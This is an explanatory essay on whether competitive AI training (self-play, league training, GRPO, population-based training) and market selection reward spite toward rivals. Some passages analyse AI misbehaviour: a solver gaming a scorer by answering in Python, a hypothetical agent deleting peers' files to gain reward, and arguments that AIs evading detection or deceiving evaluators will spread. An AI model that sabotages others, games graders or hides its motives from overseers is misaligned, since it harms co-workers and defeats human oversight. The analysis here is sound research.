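Researchers can only infer the conditions under which human envy evolved, but they can check directly whether an AI's training reward depends on how a rival does, because a programmer wrote the reward down. Not all competitive training uses such a reward, and it also appears in some training without a visible contest.

### How self-play works

*Self-play* means training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. For a two-player game, the simplest version has four steps:

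1. The same program takes both seats and plays a game.
2. The game ends, and each seat receives a reward.
3. The training algorithm makes the actions in each seat more likely if that seat did better than expected, and less likely if it did worse.
4. The updated program takes both seats in the next game.

The opponent improves whenever the agent does, so the agent always faces a player of about its own strength.

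Relative performance can enter only at step 2. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, absolute and relative rewards favor the same actions, and Ania found that this holds for any game with a fixed total payoff. In the zero-sum case, a player who gets u leaves the opponent with −u, so the player's relative payoff is u − (−u) = 2u. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action earns the most.

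When the payoffs of n players add up to zero, a player with payoff u has a relative payoff of u × n/(n − 1), so rewarding either one still favors the same outcomes. But a player who attacks a rival gains nothing if the points that rival loses go to another rival.

In a *general-sum* game, where players can gain or lose together, the result of self-play depends heavily on the reward. Suppose two copies of an agent run the two firms in Schaffer's market. If each firm's reward is its own profit, self-play should settle at the Nash output of 4 units each. If the reward is the firm's profit minus its rival's, self-play should settle at 6 units each, where neither makes a profit. The training procedure is the same in both cases, but only the second reward favours harming the rival when this doesn't raise the firm's own profit.

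The first reward doesn't make an agent considerate, because theft can still increase its reward. Copies of the same program also compete with each other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *GAMESMITH* that the update treats each seat in turn as the learner and holds the other seat's actions fixed, as part of the environment. This is necessary in a zero-sum game, because the average reward over both seats is always zero and can't be improved. In Schaffer's market, an update that counted both firms' profits together would lead the copies to make only 3 units each and earn 18 instead of 16, but counting the profits separately makes them compete as strangers would.

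### OpenAI Five and the enemy's average

In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a system trained by self-play, beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the ten months of training. The latest version played against itself in 80% of games and against older versions in the other 20%. Identical copies of one network controlled the five heroes on a team.

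A game lasts about 45 minutes and the system makes some 20,000 decisions in it, so it is hard to tell from the final result alone which of them helped. OpenAI therefore added rewards for intermediate events, such as collecting resources. These rewards weren't zero-sum, since both teams can collect gold at the same time. OpenAI made them zero-sum by subtracting the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward.

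Suppose a hero earns 5 points for gold and the five enemy heroes earn 5 points each. Its reward is zero once the enemy average is subtracted. If it stops one enemy from collecting any gold, the enemy average falls from 5 to 4 and its reward rises to 1, even though it has no more gold than before. Each of its four teammates also gains a point, so the team gains the 5 points that the enemy lost. Another setting, "team spirit", controlled how much heroes shared in their teammates' rewards.

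The subtraction may not have changed the best way to play, because the aim was to win and only one team could. But it rewarded harm to the other team immediately, instead of only through the final result. Without it, two copies could have earned reward by collecting gold side by side for as long as the game lasted.

### AlphaStar's league

Self-play can also cycle between strategies. If strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, an agent that trains only against its latest version may keep switching between them without improving. One remedy is *fictitious self-play*, in which the agent trains against all its earlier versions equally often. In two-player zero-sum games, this mixture of versions converges to a Nash equilibrium.

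In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues extended self-play to *league training*, which keeps a pool of varied opponents and trains some of them only to exploit the others. Their system, AlphaStar, plays StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds an economy and an army. Its league trained twelve agents and repeatedly added saved copies of them to the pool, producing almost 900 players in 44 days.

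| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Main agents and all saved players | To beat everyone |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents only | To find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | 6 | All saved players | To find weaknesses that the whole league shares |

Main agents and league exploiters meet an opponent more often if they tend to lose to it. Let w(B) be the share of games that opponent B wins against the agent. The probability of choosing B is then

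w(B) / (the sum of w over all possible opponents).

If three opponents beat the agent in 50%, 25% and 5% of games, it plays them in 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25% of its matches. It never plays an opponent that it always beats. Main agents also play one another with a fixed probability, which preserves the fast learning of ordinary self-play.

All twelve agents earn reward by winning, so each benefits when an opponent fails. The main exploiters earn reward only by beating the main agents, so a trick that works against a main agent succeeds even if every other player could defeat it. League exploiters benefit from the failures of any player in the pool.

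DeepMind (2019), the laboratory that built AlphaStar, compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws. The main agents train against saved copies of the exploiters and learn to resist them. In a smaller version of the experiment, main agents that trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540 against a set of test opponents. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players.

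This arrangement limits what an agent can gain by harming others. An agent can destroy an opponent's army, but it can't interfere with the opponent's training, and the saved copies never change. No reward depends on a league table, so an agent gains nothing by weakening a player it isn't facing. A losing agent also isn't replaced by a copy of the winner, as it would be in population-based training.

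Exploiters that succeed may even lose what they have learned. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), training saves a copy of a main exploiter to the pool of opponents once the exploiter reaches a high win rate or a set number of training steps. The exploiter then restarts from the network that all the agents began from, which had learned by imitating human games. In evolution, a successful exploiter would instead leave more descendants.

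In some of the training, in addition to the reward for winning, agents earned reward for following a strategy taken from a human game and received a penalty for departing from the play they had learned by imitation. Neither this added reward nor the penalty depended on the opponent's losses.

### SPIRAL and the trading game

Developers have since applied self-play to language models, the programs behind chatbots, mainly to improve their reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play three text games against themselves: tic-tac-toe; Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards; and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. The reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

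The algorithm subtracts the model's recent average in the same game and seat from each result. If the first player at tic-tac-toe has lately averaged 0.2, a win counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. This corrects for the advantage of moving first. The model's incentive to harm its opponent comes from the game's zero-sum reward. The subtraction doesn't add to that incentive, because it compares the model with its own record rather than with its opponent.

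In the trading game, the two players value the goods differently, so a trade can leave both better off. The game would be general-sum if players were rewarded for the value of their goods, but the reward depends only on who wins. In the negotiation games that Li and colleagues built on this one, the winner is the player whose goods have grown more in value.

Suppose a swap is worth 5 points to one player and 8 to the other. Both gain, but if they make no other trade, the first player loses a game that would have been a draw without the swap. If the players knew each other's valuations, they could agree only on trades that benefited them equally, because one player's lead is the other's deficit. In the actual game the valuations are private, so a trade can still happen when each player thinks they are getting the better deal.

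*Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a bargaining game with the same feature. Two players divide two dollars, and whoever gets more wins. If they run out of turns, the game is a draw. A player offered 90 cents therefore does better to stall and draw than to accept and lose. Barclay and Stoller's prizes for beating one's partner gave people the same reason to turn down money.

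The training did improve reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested their models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none involving the games. The average score rose from 34.0% to 44.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, and from 39.5% to 49.6% for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. The gains were 8 points for Octothinker-8B-Base, 2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a DeepSeek model already trained in reasoning.

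It isn't clear how much of this came from rewarding victory. When Qwen3-4B-Base only imitated 25,000 winning games by a larger model, its benchmark average rose to 39.7%, more than half of the improvement. When it learned Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent, a version of Google's Gemini, the reward for winning was the same, but its average was 33.4%, slightly below where it started. With self-play on the same game, it reached 43.4%. An opponent that keeps improving seems to matter more than the zero-sum reward itself.

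An agent trained this way can improve greatly without earning more reward. In one test, the SPIRAL model won between 50% and 52% of its games against a version of itself from 16 training steps earlier, both early and late in training. Against Gemini, which didn't change, its average win rate on the three training games rose from 12.5% to 67.4%.

Liu and colleagues did not measure social behaviour, such as whether the model became less helpful or less willing to cooperate. The closest test was Truth and Deception, a game the model had not trained on, in which one player tries to mislead the other. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 49.6% to 84.0%. The standard instruction-following version of the same model won 75.5% without this training. These win rates measure skill at a game that calls for deception, which is different from a tendency to deceive elsewhere.

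### GameSmith's synthetic games

Li and colleagues' GameSmith extends SPIRAL by having a language model write new games. It produced 26, of which 13 involve placing pieces on a grid, 9 are betting games and 4 are negotiations. The model can't change the code that assigns rewards, so every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw.

Training has two stages. First, the model imitates a larger one, Qwen3-32B, which plays the games against itself. Then it plays against its own copy and learns from the results. Li and colleagues report average scores on 13 tests of reasoning and knowledge:

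| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from imitation, which rewards a model for reproducing the larger model's play whether or not it wins. Self-play, the only stage with a competitive reward, adds 0.3 to 2.8 points. None of the 13 tests measures social behaviour.

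Even studies of explicitly social games tend to define success as winning. Wang and colleagues call their models social language agents, and their main results are win rates against other models at bargaining, negotiation and a game of tricking the opponent into saying a secret word. They also found that self-play in such games can stall because, after a while, nearly every match ended the same way. Results then no longer differed from the expected result, which left the algorithm almost nothing to learn from.

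### When one copy sets the tasks

In another kind of self-play, one copy of a model writes tasks and another solves them. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) first tried a purely zero-sum version in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*. A "challenger" writes instructions, a "solver" responds, and a separate model scores the responses. The challenger's reward is the negative of the solver's average score, so it gains from any failure, including failures caused by nonsensical instructions. A penalty for moving too far from the original model discourages such instructions.

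In some runs, the exchange still degenerated. With one scoring model, for example, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, because code earned high scores even when it didn't help. Kuba and colleagues then added a score for the quality of the exchange to both players' rewards, which meant the game was no longer zero-sum. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

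Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, give the task-writer a different reward. A "designer" writes a small program, such as a puzzle that takes several moves to solve, along with a hint. The solver attempts the puzzle both with and without the hint, and the designer's reward depends on

average score with the hint − average score without it.

The designer is rewarded for the solver's failure only if a hint would have helped. In one example about audio, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a difference of 0.35. An impossible puzzle would earn the designer nothing because the solver would fail even with the hint, and neither would a trivial one, because the solver would succeed without it.

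In the main experiments on puzzles, this difference provides 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% is highest when the solver succeeds in 40% to 60% of its attempts, so making a puzzle harder than that reduces this part of the reward. The solver earns reward for completing the task and gains nothing if the designer does badly. SPADE is self-play because one model takes both roles, but the two roles do not compete for reward.

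Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models in this way and tested them on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. The average score rose from 38.9% to 44.1% for the smallest model, from 49.8% to 55.5% for the next, and from 50.2% to 58.3% for the largest, which has 30 billion parameters. The largest model's average was 5.3 points higher than the best result from training on a fixed set of tasks. In a separate experiment, training on tasks that involve software tools raised its score on one test of tool use from 62.0% to 75.9%. These benchmarks measure success at tasks, so they don't show whether the training affected the model's behaviour towards others.

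### Comparing answers to the same question

The SPADE solver learns through *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training language models. It looks like selection for relative performance even when the model has no opponent. The model answers the same question several times, and a grader gives each answer a reward. As *DAPO* (2025) sets out the formula, the *advantage* of an answer is

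(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model gives four answers, each scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If two are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one is right, its advantage is about 1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

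The formula's numerator is relative payoff multiplied by a constant. With four answers, an answer's reward minus the group's mean is always three quarters of the difference between its reward and the average of the other three. A right answer has a larger advantage when the others are wrong, so an answer that could make the others wrong would benefit.

But the model normally writes each answer separately, and the grader scores each one on its own, so no answer can change another's reward. The only way to raise an answer's advantage is therefore to raise its own reward, since it cannot lower the others'.

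Li and colleagues state a similar condition. Subtracting an average from the reward doesn't change the expected direction of learning, as long as the average doesn't depend on the actions being evaluated. An agent that can lower the rewards of others in its group breaks this condition, because its actions change the average.

This could happen if several attempts shared an environment, such as four copies of a programming agent working on the same task in the same folder. If all four succeed, each gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of zero. If one deletes the others' files and only it succeeds, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs is about −0.58. The algorithm would make deleting files more likely, even though the average reward fell from 1 to 0.25.

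Dividing by the spread makes this worse. Suppose the sabotage takes so much time that the saboteur's own reward falls from 1 to 0.1, while the others still get 0. The saboteur's advantage is again 1.73, because the spread has shrunk in proportion to its lead. As long as the others all get the same lower reward, the saboteur's advantage doesn't depend on how much of its own reward it gives up. In SPADE, by contrast, each attempt is an independent play of the puzzle, so one attempt can't spoil another.

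Training could also reward harm if a grader compared the answers side by side, because an answer might then gain by persuading the grader that the others were wrong. GRPO can also be combined with self-play, as in one of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested. The game's reward then favors harming the opponent, even if the attempts in a group can't affect one another.

### The two conditions in each method

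The table shows how the two conditions for rewarding harm apply to each method. In the GRPO rows, the rivals are the other attempts in the group.

| Method | Does a rival's result affect the reward? | Can the agent lower that result? | Does the reward favour harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play on own payoff in a general-sum game | No | Yes | Only if it also raises the agent's own payoff |
| Self-play in a two-player zero-sum game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
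| OpenAI Five | Yes, through the enemy team's average | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaStar: main agents and league exploiters | Yes, the current opponent's | Yes, but only during the match | Yes |
| AlphaStar: main exploiters | Yes, the main agent's | Yes, but only during the match | Yes, against main agents alone |
| SPIRAL, and GameSmith's self-play stage | Yes, even in trading games | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-sum Language Self-Play: challenger | Yes, the solver's | Yes, through the instructions it writes | Yes |
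| SPADE: designer | Yes, the solver's | Yes, through the puzzles it writes | Only up to a point, since impossible puzzles earn nothing |
| GRPO with separate attempts, including SPADE's solver | Yes | No | No |
| GRPO with a shared environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

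## Does choosing winners from a population of learners add a reason to harm?

A developer can reward each agent only for its own payoff and still train fifty agents side by side, discarding the weak ones and copying the strong. Selection then depends on how the agents perform relative to one another, even though their rewards don't. Economists studied a similar situation in simulated markets, where firms learned either by copying one another or from their own experience.

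### Firms that copy and firms that learn alone

They used a *genetic algorithm*, a search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps a set of candidate solutions, picks high-scoring ones more often as parents, combines parts of them and makes a few random changes. In the market simulations, each candidate is a rule that tells a firm how much to produce, and its score depends on the profit it brings.

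*An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning* (Vriend, 2000) applied the algorithm to a Cournot market in two ways. Under social learning, each firm has one rule and a single algorithm selects among all the firms' rules, so profitable rules spread from firm to firm. Under individual learning, each firm has its own collection of rules and its own algorithm, which selects only from that collection. Social learning led to the competitive outcome, while individual learning led to the Nash equilibrium. Vriend attributed the difference to the spite effect.

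*Economic Modeling Using Evolutionary Algorithms* (Waltman, van Eck and colleagues, 2009) simulates a market in which four firms sell at a price of 256 minus their total output, and each unit costs 56 to make. Each firm makes 40 units and earns 1,600 at the Nash equilibrium, but makes 50 units and earns nothing at the competitive outcome.

Suppose all four firms make 40 units, and then one tries 45. The price drops from 96 to 91, so that firm earns 1,575 and the others earn 1,400 each. Under social learning, the 45-unit rule competes with the other firms' rules and wins by 1,575 to 1,400. Under individual learning, it competes with the same firm's 40-unit rule, which earned 1,600 in an earlier round, and loses. The harm to the other firms is the same in both cases, but it helps the 45-unit rule only under social learning.

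Waltman and colleagues ran five versions of social learning 100 times each, for 10,000 rounds a run. In the three versions that stored outputs as ordinary numbers, the firms settled at about 50 units. The other two stored outputs as strings of seven binary digits, and many of their runs got stuck at 47 or 64.

At 64 units each, every firm loses 3,584 a round. Changing a single digit of 64 in binary gives either a larger number or zero, so a firm can cut output in one step only by stopping production. A firm that stops earns zero, but the price rises and its three rivals now earn 512 each. Because the firm earns less than its rivals, selection removes the rule that saved it 3,584. Waltman and colleagues rightly treat the output levels where firms get stuck as side effects of binary storage, which has no economic meaning. Still, a firm that compared its profit with its own past losses would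 not stay stuck at 64.

### The dispute over individual learning

Jasmina Arifovic had found in 1994 that firms reached the competitive outcome under both individual and social learning. In *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, Arifovic and Maschek (2006) varied both the algorithm and the market. They concluded that Vriend's Nash result depended on both how the algorithm scored the rules and a particular cost function. Their simulations confirmed his result for social learning.

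*Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning* (Vallee and Yildizoglu, 2007) explains why the scoring matters so much. In one method, a firm scores all its rules every round, including those it didn't use, by calculating what each would have earned at the last price. If that price was 96, which gives a profit of 40 per unit, the rule for making 45 units scores 1,800 and the rule for making 40 units scores 1,600. But making 45 units would actually earn 1,575, because the extra units lower the price. Firms that ignore this effect keep expanding production until they reach the competitive outcome.

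Vriend's firms used their rules for 100 rounds between updates and scored them on the profits they actually earned. Vallee and Yildizoglu tested scoring on both actual and hypothetical profits with 20 firms, in a market where the price is 82.09 at the Nash equilibrium and 74.18 at the competitive outcome. They ran each set-up 25 times. When firms scored rules on hypothetical profits, the price quickly reached the competitive level in every run.

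With real profits, the result depended on how often the algorithm updated the rules. Firms that updated after every round had trouble finding the Nash price. Those that waited 50 or 100 rounds found it, as long as they chose rules partly at random. Firms that always used their highest-scoring rule tended to cut output too far. A firm can apparently learn how its output affects the price only if it tries the same rules repeatedly against a variety of rivals' choices.

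Arifovic and Maschek were therefore right that scoring matters, but Vriend's result doesn't depend on his linear cost function. Vallee and Yildizoglu got the same result with costs that rise faster than output. They reached the same conclusion in a revised version of their analysis, *Convergence in the finite Cournot oligopoly with social and individual learning*, published in 2009.

The dispute also shows that firms can reach the competitive outcome by ignoring their own effect on the price, without gaining anything from their rivals' losses. Overproduction alone is therefore weak evidence of the spite effect. Riechmann (2006), in *Cournot or Walras?*, goes further and attributes the entire gap between social and individual learning to how much the learners know and how well they reason.

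### Copying from a larger pool

In another set of simulations, firms reached the Nash equilibrium when they shared rules but not when they learned alone. Protopapas, Battaglia and Kosmatopoulos (2009), in *Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithms for Establishing Nash Equilibrium in Symmetric Cournot Games*, simulated markets of 4 and 20 firms, each with 20 to 50 rules. In the social version, the algorithm pooled all the firms' rules before selecting.

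The result for firms that learned alone conflicts with Vriend's less than it seems. Protopapas and colleagues checked whether each firm's own rules came close to the Nash output, but they describe Vriend's result as being about the market's total output and price. Those can be at Nash levels even if individual firms are not.

The size of the pool helps explain the result for firms that shared rules. Vriend's social learners had one rule per firm, so each rule competed only with rules in the market at the same time. In the smallest market that Protopapas and colleagues simulated, the pool held at least 80 rules, with only four in use in any round. A rule that hurt its three current rivals therefore left at least 76 other competitors in the pool unharmed.

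Alkemade, La Poutré and Amman (2004), in *The separation of economic versus EA parameters in EA-learning*, had already varied the size of the pool in the four-firm market from 4 rules to 200. With about 100 rules, the firms settled near the Nash output of 40 units. With only four, the outcome changed with technical details such as the number of binary digits. Because of an error in the simulations, later versions of this work overstated how erratic the small pools were. Waltman and van Eck (2008), in *Robust Evolutionary Algorithm Design for Socio-Economic Simulation*, welcomed the correction but accepted that pool size matters. They suggested that Vega Redondo's theorem about copying might fail if there were more rules than firms.

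Schaffer's condition explains why. Suppose every rule in a pool of N is to make q units, and a mutant rule makes slightly more. Each extra unit brings the mutant's firm about 200 − 5q and takes about q from each of its three rivals. The average loss among the other N − 1 rules is therefore 3q/(N − 1). Expansion stops paying when

200 − 5q + 3q/(N − 1) = 0.

| Rules in the pool | Stable output per firm |
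|---|---|
| 4 | 50 |
| 10 | 42.9 |
| 30 | 40.8 |
| 100 | 40.2 |
| Unlimited | 40 |

Copying therefore rewards harming rivals only to the extent that the rivals make up a large share of those competing to have their rules copied.

### Population-based training

Developers of neural networks use a similar procedure. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, designed it to tune *hyperparameters*, the settings that a developer normally chooses before training, such as how much the network changes after each batch of experience. In *population-based training*, many networks learn in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters. From time to time:

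1. Each network compares its score with those of the others.
2. A network that is doing badly discards what it has learned and copies both the parameters and the hyperparameters of a better one.
3. It randomly alters the copied hyperparameters and goes on learning.

Training has an inner loop, in which each network learns from its own reward or data, and an outer loop, which selects the networks to copy. Each copy keeps what the network has learned as well as its settings, as if children inherited their parents' skills. If a network happened to learn a harmful habit that improved its standing, the outer loop would copy that habit too.

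Often the outer loop can't reward harm at all. Jaderberg and colleagues also used the method for tasks such as generating data, where each network works alone and can't affect the others' scores. The method's known weakness on such tasks is that it copies whichever network is ahead at the moment, so it can favour settings that bring quick gains but worse results later, as *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out.

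If the agents play in the same games, they can lower one another's scores, and the two loops may then push in opposite directions. Suppose an agent's reward is its own payoff, and it can harm another agent by giving up a little of that payoff. The inner loop discourages this because it lowers the agent's reward, but the outer loop may favour it because the agent's rivals lose more. The outer loop acts less often, and its push is weak in a large population, so we should expect the inner loop to prevail in most cases. This could change if the outer loop also controlled what the agent finds rewarding.

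### Evolving what an agent finds rewarding

Max Jaderberg, Wojciech Czarnecki and other researchers at DeepMind gave the outer loop this power in work published in 2019. They trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. Like OpenAI Five, the agents also learned from intermediate events, but each had its own internal reward, set by weights on events such as capturing the flag or tagging an opponent. The inner loop taught each agent to earn its internal reward. When an agent's chance of winning was much lower than another's, the outer loop replaced its network and reward weights with copies of the stronger agent's, then slightly altered the reward weights.

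The outer loop selected motives by relative success, as in the indirect evolutionary approach. If a large weight on tagging opponents helped agents win, it became more common, and agents with that weight earned internal reward for a tag even when it didn't affect the result. But the game already favoured harming opponents, because one side's win is the other's loss, and the outer loop only changed how agents learned to do it. The weights also applied to events in the game, not to other players' rewards, so they could not represent spite as economists define it.

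*Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used the same training framework but removed this restriction. A very small neural network, the reward network, computed each agent's internal reward from the recent rewards of all players in the match. The outer loop evolved this network's parameters, which could make an agent enjoy or dislike other players' success. The agent learned from the sum of its internal reward and its reward from the game, but selection in the outer loop depended only on the reward from the game.

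The agents played two games in which everyone collects apples and each apple is worth 1 point:

- In Cleanup, waste builds up in a body of water and apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean it, which earns nothing.
- In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who pick too fast destroy the supply.

In both games a player can also tag another, in which case the tagger loses 1 point and the victim loses 50. Each match had five players, drawn from a population of 50, and lasted 1,000 steps.

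### Which schemes produced cooperation?

Wang and colleagues varied how they matched the players and how they selected the reward networks.

| Matching | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | No reward in Cleanup, about 400 points per match in Harvest |
| By cooperativeness | None | Same as above |
| Random | Each agent has its own | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
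| By cooperativeness | Each agent has its own | Very good in both |
| Random | All five players in a match share one | Very good in both |

In Harvest, the group gets 400 points if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Wang and colleagues found that when agents had their own reward networks and random partners, the networks tended to become selfish. An agent whose network rewarded it for others' success would clean the water for its four random partners, and the outer loop would then copy those partners, which had spent the time picking apples.

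Matching by cooperativeness solves this by giving helpful agents helpful partners. In Cleanup, Wang and colleagues measured cooperativeness by how long an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, they counted an agent as more cooperative the further its score fell below the average for all players. This reverses the usual reward for relative payoff, because an agent that outscores others by harming them gets less cooperative partners. The Harvest measure is crude, since an agent that is merely bad at finding apples also looks cooperative. Wang and colleagues add that training environments of this kind don't normally provide an honest signal of how cooperative an agent is.

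Matching alone achieved nothing, probably because an agent learns from the rewards it gets during a match. Cleaning earns it nothing then, and the better partners that cleaning brings come only later. The evolved reward made cleaning worthwhile immediately.

### Scoring the group

The scheme in which agents share a reward network needs no such signal. Before each match, the researchers drew five agents at random and gave them all the same reward network, taken from a separate population. They scored that network on the five agents' total points. They still scored the rest of each agent, the part that chooses its actions, on the agent's own points.

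Neither condition for rewarding harm between players in a match holds for these reward networks. The total counts a victim's loss in full, so a tag lowers the total by 51 points unless it prevents a greater loss, for example by deterring a player from stripping the orchard. Reward networks compete to be copied, but they can't hurt their competitors because no two of them are ever in the same match. If two groups with different reward networks shared an orchard, selection could again favor harming the other group.

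The shared reward networks that performed best evolved different motives in the two games. In Cleanup, players found it rewarding when others earned points. In Harvest, the network had two large weights of opposite sign, and Wang and colleagues suggest that players there needed a more complex motive to stop one another from picking too much.

Players in Harvest tagged each other more when each had its own reward network than when they shared one. A spite effect from how the researchers compared the agents is probably not the full explanation, because tagging was also more common when the reward network used the points players expected to earn instead of those they had earned. Wang and colleagues also don't report the weights of the individual reward networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether any network rewarded agents for another player's loss.

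### How strong is the pressure in a realistic population?

The tag is a convenient test of the 1/(N − 1) rule. Suppose a tag's only effects are to take 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the victim. Whether tagging helps the tagger get copied then depends on which learners the tagger competes with.

| Tagger competes with | Rivals' average loss | Tagger's relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 others in the match | 12.5 | +11.5 |
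| The 49 others in the population | 1.02 | +0.02 |
| The 499 others in a population of 500 | 0.10 | −0.90 |

With the 50 agents in this experiment, selection only just favours tagging, and with 52 it would oppose tagging. The small gain at 50 would probably have no effect, because the outer loop can't measure scores precisely enough. Wang and colleagues scored agents on a running average that is about as precise as a plain average of 2,000 matches. If an agent's points typically varied by 40 from match to match, this average would be off by about 0.9 points, while an agent that tagged someone ten times in every match would gain only 0.2 points.

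When a developer compares average scores across a population of 30, a harmful act must generally lower other agents' scores by more than 29 times as much as it lowers the agent's own for selection to favor it. Few acts are likely to do this, so in populations of this size or larger, the outer loop usually adds a negligible reason to harm.

As before, a large population gives no protection against harm that an agent can do without lowering its own performance, or against harm that reaches every competitor at once. A developer who averages over enough matches could end up selecting for the first kind. The second kind can't arise in matches of five, because an agent in a population of 50 can reach at most 4 of its 49 competitors at a time.

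A developer can also make a large population behave like a small one by comparing each agent with only a few others. If the loser of each match copies the winner, lowering the opponent's score by a point helps an agent as much as raising its own by a point, as in Morgan and Steiglitz's model when α is 1. The same problem arises if a developer trains hundreds of agents but picks the final one by having the best four play against each other. Each finalist then has only three rivals, and harming them improves its score relative to theirs whenever the total damage is more than three times its own loss.

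## How far does the comparison between evolution and AI training hold?

So far, developers or researchers have deliberately set up every form of competition between AI systems. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will undergo natural selection even if nobody arranges a tournament, because companies and governments compete to use the most effective ones. He expects this selection to produce selfish systems.

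### Hendrycks's argument

The argument for the comparison starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must vary, later generations must retain features of earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems meet all three because companies build many different systems and base new versions on old ones, and some systems attract more users and imitators than others.

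The rest of the argument is that less scrupulous systems will spread. An agent that will break a rule when nobody is likely to notice has every option a scrupulous agent has, plus a few more, so it should usually get better results. Companies can see results more easily than methods, so they copy the less scrupulous agent, and companies that refuse lose business. Among animals, kinship and the prospect of returned favours can make helping others worthwhile. But AI systems aren't related to people, and once they outperform people at everything, they would have little to gain from our favours.

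This depends heavily on how often companies catch the rule-breaker. Suppose an unscrupulous agent gets 10% more done than an honest one, and companies copy agents in proportion to their output but drop any that they catch. If they catch it with probability q in each round of copying, its fitness relative to the honest agent is

1.1 × (1 − q).

It spreads if q is below about 9% and declines if q is higher. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which agent will win.

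Spite differs from selfishness because a spiteful agent harms itself to harm a rival. Even if Hendrycks is right that selection favors selfish AIs, spite would spread only where success is relative and agents can lower one another's scores.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from reproducing, they note, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. They argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it will happen, then draws a conclusion that follows only if selection is blind, with nobody choosing the survivors.

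Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which processes can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents, and variations are mostly small and undirected. AI engineers, by contrast, make large changes with some idea of what the changes will do, and they copy features from competitors. Most importantly for Boudry and Friederich, people decide which systems to develop and release. They call a population domesticated as long as people control its reproduction.

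Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, as they acknowledge. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. A breeder may want a dog that is gentle with its owner and vicious towards other dogs. Similarly, customers who insist on a polite and obedient assistant may never check how it treats another company's assistant, so selection may not remove behavior that harms rival AI systems.

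### Can breeders see what they are selecting?

Boudry and Friederich's reply also assumes that developers can recognise the traits they want to remove. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels doubt this. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that people can test complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also selected on outward traits for millennia, without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but a breeder who lives with a dog sees most of its behaviour, while a developer may see only a small part of an AI system's.

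*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI programs that design their own descendants, while people decide how much computing power each line of descendants receives. If deceiving the evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. For example, a program that scores 8 for ability and 3 for deception would get more computing power than an honest one that scores 10 for ability. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgement. The model leaves out communication between programs, so it doesn't cover harm to rivals.

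Boudry and Friederich consider a different kind of deception, in which an AI system hides its selfish motives from the people selecting it. They object that this story is nearly circular, because the system must already be selfish to want to hide anything. Harris's result doesn't have this problem, because a tendency to produce work that looks better than it is can spread without any motive.

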